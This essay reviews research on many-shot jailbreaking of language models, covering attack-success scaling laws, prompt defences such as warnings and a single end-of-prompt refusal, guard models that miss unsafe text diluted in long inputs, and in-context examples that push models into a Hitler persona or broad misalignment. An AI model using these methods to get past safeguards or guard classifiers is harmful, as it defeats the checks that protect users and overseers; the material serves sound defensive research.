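The law treats all examples as equally informative, which is reasonable for a list of similar questions but not for ordinary text. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B rate the emotional tone of short stories after each sentence. Its happiness ratings for one story fell when the hero dropped into a hole, and they recovered after the rescue. Bigelow and colleagues note that the amount of evidence varies enormously with the text, which makes such changes hard to model directly. A long conversation that drifts towards harmful topics may be more like a story than a list of questions, in which case N* would have no clear meaning.

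A simpler sigmoid law has also worked for jailbreaks of models that accept both images and text. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) models the log odds of success as a weighted sum of the number of harmful examples and several other features of the prompt. Making the log odds linear in the number of examples is like setting alpha to zero. With weights fitted to some of the measurements, the model predicted the rest with an average error of 3.1 percentage points and a root-mean-square error of 3.5. Repeated runs of the same test typically varied by one to three points, so the predictions could not have been much more accurate.

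Judging by the published success rates, though, evidence seems to grow more slowly than the number of examples. On text requests, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gave harmful answers 21.5 percent of the time with no examples, 43.5 percent with four, 53.1 percent with eight and 61.7 percent with twelve. In log odds, the first four examples added 1.03, the next four 0.38 and the last four 0.35. Given the first increase, the belief-dynamics law with alpha at 0.5 would predict 0.43 and 0.33 for the next two. The 2-billion-parameter version came closer to a straight line, with increases of 0.61, 0.49 and 0.36.

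A success rate that levels off below 100 percent would produce a similar bend, and twelve examples are too few to distinguish between the two explanations. They are also far too few to show whether Zhang and colleagues' law holds for prompts with hundreds of examples.

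## Warnings, filters and guard models on long inputs

If training doesn't reduce the power law's slope to zero, a company that runs a model as a service can also sanitize the input, add its own text to the prompt, or have a second model check the inputs and outputs.

### Refusals and warnings around 205 examples

Anil and colleagues tested two defences that add text to the prompt, using Claude 2.0 and 256 harmful questions, each preceded by between 8 and 205 harmful examples. In the first defence, they opened the prompt with 20 other harmful questions, each followed by a refusal that Claude 2.0 had written and the researchers had checked. In the second, they warned the model in a paragraph before the prompt that the question might be a trick but might also be harmless, and told it to weigh the intent before answering. They also added a short reminder after the prompt.

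With 205 harmful examples, the attack succeeded 61 percent of the time with no defence, 54 percent with the refusals and 2 percent with the warnings. The main text describes these as results for deception, but the appendix describes questions from every category. The appendix is probably right, because the 61 percent rate is closer to the main experiment's average across the four categories (59 percent) than to its rate for deception (73 percent) with the same number of examples.

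The small effect of the refusals is roughly what we would expect if each refusal cancelled one harmful example. Between 128 and 205 examples, the average success rate in the main experiment rose from 46 to 59 percent, or about 0.17 points per example, so 20 refusals would lower it by about 3 points. The measured drop was 7 points, but with 256 questions the difference could be chance. Anil and colleagues accept that more refusals might work better, but they consider a defence impractical if it has to grow with the attack.

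The warnings did far better, and the power laws for shot count have no term for them. A rate of 2 percent is about five responses out of 256, few enough for the classifier's errors to matter. The study did not test the opening paragraph and the closing reminder separately, so either could account for most of the effect. It also measured only success rates, which can't show whether the warnings flattened the curve or only shifted it.

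They also did not measure how the warnings affect the model's usefulness, leaving that to future work. This is a serious gap, because a company would have to put the warnings around every request, and nearly all requests are harmless.

### One refusal at the end

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* proposes SafeEnd, a defence that adds a single exchange after the user's request. In it, someone asks how to get past security checks and the assistant refuses. The exchange is the same for every model and request. The table gives the success rate, in percent, of many-shot attacks on HarmBench requests.

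| Model | No defence | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 4.2 |

The paper labels these as results for 32 examples, but its text reports that Llama reached 63.5 percent at 64 examples and that Qwen rose from 22.0 percent at 32 to 39.5 percent at 256. The undefended figures for those two models therefore appear to be their highest rates, not their rates at 32 examples.

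Other defences were much less effective on Llama. Inserting ten refusals lowered its rate to 55.0 percent, a drop similar to the one on Claude 2.0. A perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, lowered it to 56.5 percent. This small effect is unsurprising because a many-shot prompt consists of fluent questions and answers. Two fine-tuning methods lowered the rate more, to 28.0 and 25.0 percent.

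SafeEnd had little effect on ordinary tasks. Llama's average over seven benchmarks, two of them with long documents, fell from 33.9 to 33.6. On two sets of harmless requests, Llama's refusal rate rose by 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points. Qwen's refusal rate doubled on one set, but only from 1.6 to 3.2 percent. However, none of these benchmarks tests whether a model still learns from a long list of harmless examples, the ability that a refusal at the end of the list seems most likely to disturb.

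### Why one late example might outweigh many

The paper explains many-shot jailbreaking as a temporary version of harmful fine-tuning. As evidence, it reports that the model's representation of a fixed harmful request drifts as harmful examples accumulate. With one example, the representation is among those of other harmful requests, but by 16 examples it has moved to the region of harmless requests.

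To connect this drift with training, let Z(x; θ) be the representation of request x in a model with weights θ, and let g_i be the gradient of the loss on harmful example i. If N examples act like a small training step of size η, the first-order approximation is

Z(x; θ - (η/N) Σ g_i) ≈ Z(x; θ) - (η/N) Σ ∇Z g_i

where ∇Z says how the representation responds to changes in the weights. On this account, a refusal contributes a gradient in the opposite direction. The paper argues that this gradient is unusually strong, because safety training has taught the model to meet many different harmful requests with much the same refusal.

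The drift is evidence that examples change how the model represents a request, but the formula explains less than the paper suggests. The formula divides by N, so it averages the gradients. If all the examples push in a similar direction, the total shift is the same for 10 examples as for 100, so the formula doesn't explain why longer attacks work better. The order of the text is also a problem, because these models process text from left to right and a refusal placed after the request can't change how the request is represented. It can only affect what comes later, including the point where the reply begins.

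A strong gradient would also not explain why the same refusal did so much less in other positions. These are success rates for Llama, in percent:

| Position of the refusal | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 74.8 |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| Middle of the examples | 42.5 | 51.2 |
| After the request | 4.2 | 4.5 |

The Bayesian law allows one refusal to outweigh several harmful answers. Suppose a malevolent assistant gives a harmful answer with probability 0.999 and an ordinary assistant does so with probability 0.5. Each harmful answer doubles the odds that the assistant is malevolent. A refusal multiplies those odds by 0.001/0.5, or 1/500, which undoes about nine harmful answers. But the order of multiplication doesn't matter, so under this law the refusal should work equally well at the start.

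The order of the examples would matter if each new one shrank the weight of the earlier ones by a fixed proportion. On HarmBench, the refusal lowered the log odds of success by 3.68 at the end of the list and by 0.23 at the start. Under this assumption, the full list cut the refusal's weight to 6.3 percent. Half the list should cut it to the square root of that, 25 percent, so a refusal in the middle should lower the log odds by 0.92. The measured figure is 0.86. On AdvBench, the same calculation predicts 1.09, and the measured figure is 1.04.

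That is a close match, though it comes from one model and from log odds of average rates. It also implies that, if the list had 32 examples, each one reduced the weight of those before it by about 8 percent, so a list of any length could never count for more than about 12 fresh examples. Llama's success rate did stop rising after 64 examples, which fits this limit. But Qwen's kept rising to 256, and Claude 2.0's was still rising at 205, so heavy discounting can't fully explain their results.

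A simpler explanation is that the model copies the most recent answer to a harmful question in its context. Both defences that worked, the warnings on Claude 2.0 and the late refusal, put safety text immediately before the reply.

The reported results don't show whether a late refusal stops the attack at every length or only delays it. In the belief-dynamics law, the refusal would subtract a fixed amount from the log odds, so enough further examples would overcome it. The paper reports that Qwen's rate with SafeEnd stayed at or below about 3.5 percent from 32 to 256 examples. This is consistent with a constant subtraction, because Qwen's undefended log odds rose by only 0.84 over that range, which would have raised the defended rate from about 1.5 to 3.5 percent. Longer prompts would be a better test. So would attackers who know about the defence, a case the paper leaves to future work.

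Other experiments suggest that counter-examples can have little effect against a strong enough prior. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 until it took on the persona of Adolf Hitler, then filled the prompt with ordinary AI-assistant answers. These answers recovered 68 percent of the lost alignment score after two passes over the fine-tuning data, but only 14 percent after five.

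### Guard models that lose the unsafe passage

A guard model is a separate model that labels a prompt or a reply as safe or unsafe. Developers have mostly trained and tested these models on short texts. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard models on long texts, counting two models twice because each has a strict and a loose setting.

Researchers hid a short text with a known label in neutral Wikipedia passages, at lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. On average, the guard models caught 73 percent of the unsafe texts at the shortest length and 23 percent at the longest. WildGuard fell from 86 percent to 0.1 percent, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell the least, from 84 percent to 69 percent. The average share of safe texts labelled correctly barely changed. Because false alarms hardly increase, a company running a guard model may not notice when it misses most unsafe material.

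To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, Chen and colleagues also padded the input with copies of the unsafe text. Recall (the share of unsafe texts caught) fell by 18 points, compared with 51 points when the padding was harmless, so most of the failure comes from dilution, but length also contributes.

The proposed explanation is that harmless tokens take attention away from unsafe ones, because an attention head divides a fixed total among the tokens it reads. For example, suppose 200 unsafe tokens each get 20 times the weight of a harmless token. In a text of 256 tokens, the unsafe passage gets 4,000/(4,000 + 56), or 99 percent, of the attention. In a text of 32,768 tokens, it gets 4,000/(4,000 + 32,568), or 11 percent. In six real guard models, the unsafe passage's share fell by a factor of three to five, and the gap between the scores for "unsafe" and "safe" narrowed as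 the share fell.

Two interventions tested this explanation. Hiding everything except the unsafe text raised recall from 48 to 70 percent. Keeping an equal amount of random filler instead lowered it to 24 percent, so shortening the input alone did not explain the gain. Multiplying the attention that selected heads paid to the unsafe text by eight raised recall by only 6.4 points. Diluted attention in those heads is therefore part of the cause, but probably not most of it.

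Chen and colleagues propose two repairs, neither of which needs further training:

- Chunked detection splits the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checks each one, and flags the whole input if the guard flags any piece.
- Attention sharpening lowers the temperature of the selected heads. In the example above, a temperature of 0.5 would square the 20-to-1 ratio to 400 to 1 and raise the unsafe passage's share from 11 to 71 percent.

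Across five test sets, chunking improved the six guards' scores by an average of 21.8 points and sharpening by 12.6, with settings chosen to suit the input's length. Chunking takes more computation and gives a guard more chances to raise a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless 512-word pieces, independently of one another, it would flag 47 percent of harmless texts with 64 pieces. The tests that included safe texts penalise false alarms. PolyGuard, which was already fairly robust, gained nothing overall from chunking.

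As many-shot attacks grew from 4k to 64k in length, the guards' average recall fell from 93 to 39 percent. Dilution by harmless text can't explain this drop, because harmful material fills the prompts. The guard YuFeng-XGuard caught only 11 percent of the attacks, mainly because 88 percent of its outputs no longer had the required format. Chen and colleagues attribute these formatting failures to the examples in the prompt, so a guard that is itself a language model can be influenced by the pattern it is supposed to detect. Chunking raised recall to 100 percent for all six guards, but this test contained only attacks, so it did not measure false alarms.

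The SafeEnd experiments used LlamaGuard-3 as their judge, which in these results caught only 66 percent of unsafe texts even at 256 words. Some of SafeEnd's published success rates may therefore be too low, but missing a third of harmful replies would not by itself explain the drop from 63.5 to 4.2 percent.

Kim and colleagues found that a long input can by itself weaken a model's safety behaviour, so a defence that checks only for harmful examples is incomplete.

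### Narrow examples, broad misbehaviour

Examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour can lead a model to answer harmful requests, and can also change how it answers unrelated, innocent questions. Researchers call the second effect emergent misalignment, and first saw it in models fine-tuned on narrow harmful data.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked 64 questions on other matters, such as its wishes and opinions. When the prompt presented the advice as an assistant's answers, the rate of misaligned replies was 30 to 32 percentage points higher than when it presented the same advice as documents to consult. With documents, the rate stayed below 1 percent. The gap remained when the researchers removed every question close to money, danger, medicine or crime. For harmful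 text to have this effect, the model therefore has to treat it as behaviour to continue, and a list of worked examples makes that more likely.

More examples did not make the effect stronger. The table gives the percentage of coherent replies that were misaligned, for examples of bad financial advice and of false beliefs.

| Examples | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
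| Financial advice | 40.6 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 27.4 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| False beliefs | 3.3 | 16.1 | 14.3 | 17.2 | 15.6 | 9.4 | 12.7 |

On the financial examples, the model refused more often as the lists grew, which is the opposite of the pattern in many-shot jailbreaking. A long list of reckless advice may be easier to recognise as something not to imitate. But the test used only one set of examples, so the increase in refusals could come from the particular examples added or from the length of the prompt.

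Berczi and colleagues found the more familiar pattern with examples that gave a model nothing to refuse. They filled the prompt with true, harmless biographical facts about Hitler, in question-and-answer form. After about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B became more likely than not to identify as him, and the belief-dynamics law fitted the curve well. The model's average alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on five unrelated questions, and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38. Lists about German cities, Israeli dishes or birds had essentially no such effect, even with 90 examples, possibly because they gave the model no familiar persona to move towards.

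Neither study shows a clear effect of model size. Among the models Liu and colleagues tested, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers in 10.9 percent of replies after the financial examples, and Kimi K2.5 in 1.6 percent. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none, but with 32 replies per condition, the test could easily have missed a true rate of up to about 9 percent. Open Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 72 billion parameters mostly stayed near zero, some even with 128 examples, so there was no trend to measure. In the Hitler experiments, Llama 70B shifted fastest, Qwen3-Next 80B was in between and GPT-OSS 120B resisted most. These three models come from different developers, so their training could matter more than their size.

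A warning also worked well in tests by Liu and colleagues. They took prompts that produced misaligned replies 40 to 56 percent of the time and added a system message, which carries the developer's instructions, telling the model to treat the supplied text as untrusted evidence. In each of four tests, none of the 105 replies was then misaligned. The model could still use information that appeared only in the untrusted text, so the warning did not work by making it ignore that text. They did not test attacks optimised against the message.

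### What deployed models use

Current services combine several of these layers. Claude Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect potential misuse. Anthropic reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, improved how Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. Anthropic also says it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, but it does not give a figure for any number of examples. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations.

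All the many-shot success rates above come from older models, with prompts far shorter than the million tokens that current context windows hold. The guard-model tests are newer, but they cover only open guard models and inputs of up to 64k tokens. They don't show how well a company's private classifiers work on a million-token input, particularly if the company already splits long inputs into pieces.

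Testing a model only with single requests can miss jailbreaks that succeed in longer conversations. VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo's independent evaluation of GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, found a jailbreak success rate of 4.3 percent at baseline and 78.5 percent in conversations of several turns. These figures don't measure many-shot jailbreaking, because in a conversation of several turns the attacker responds to the model's real answers instead of supplying a finished list.
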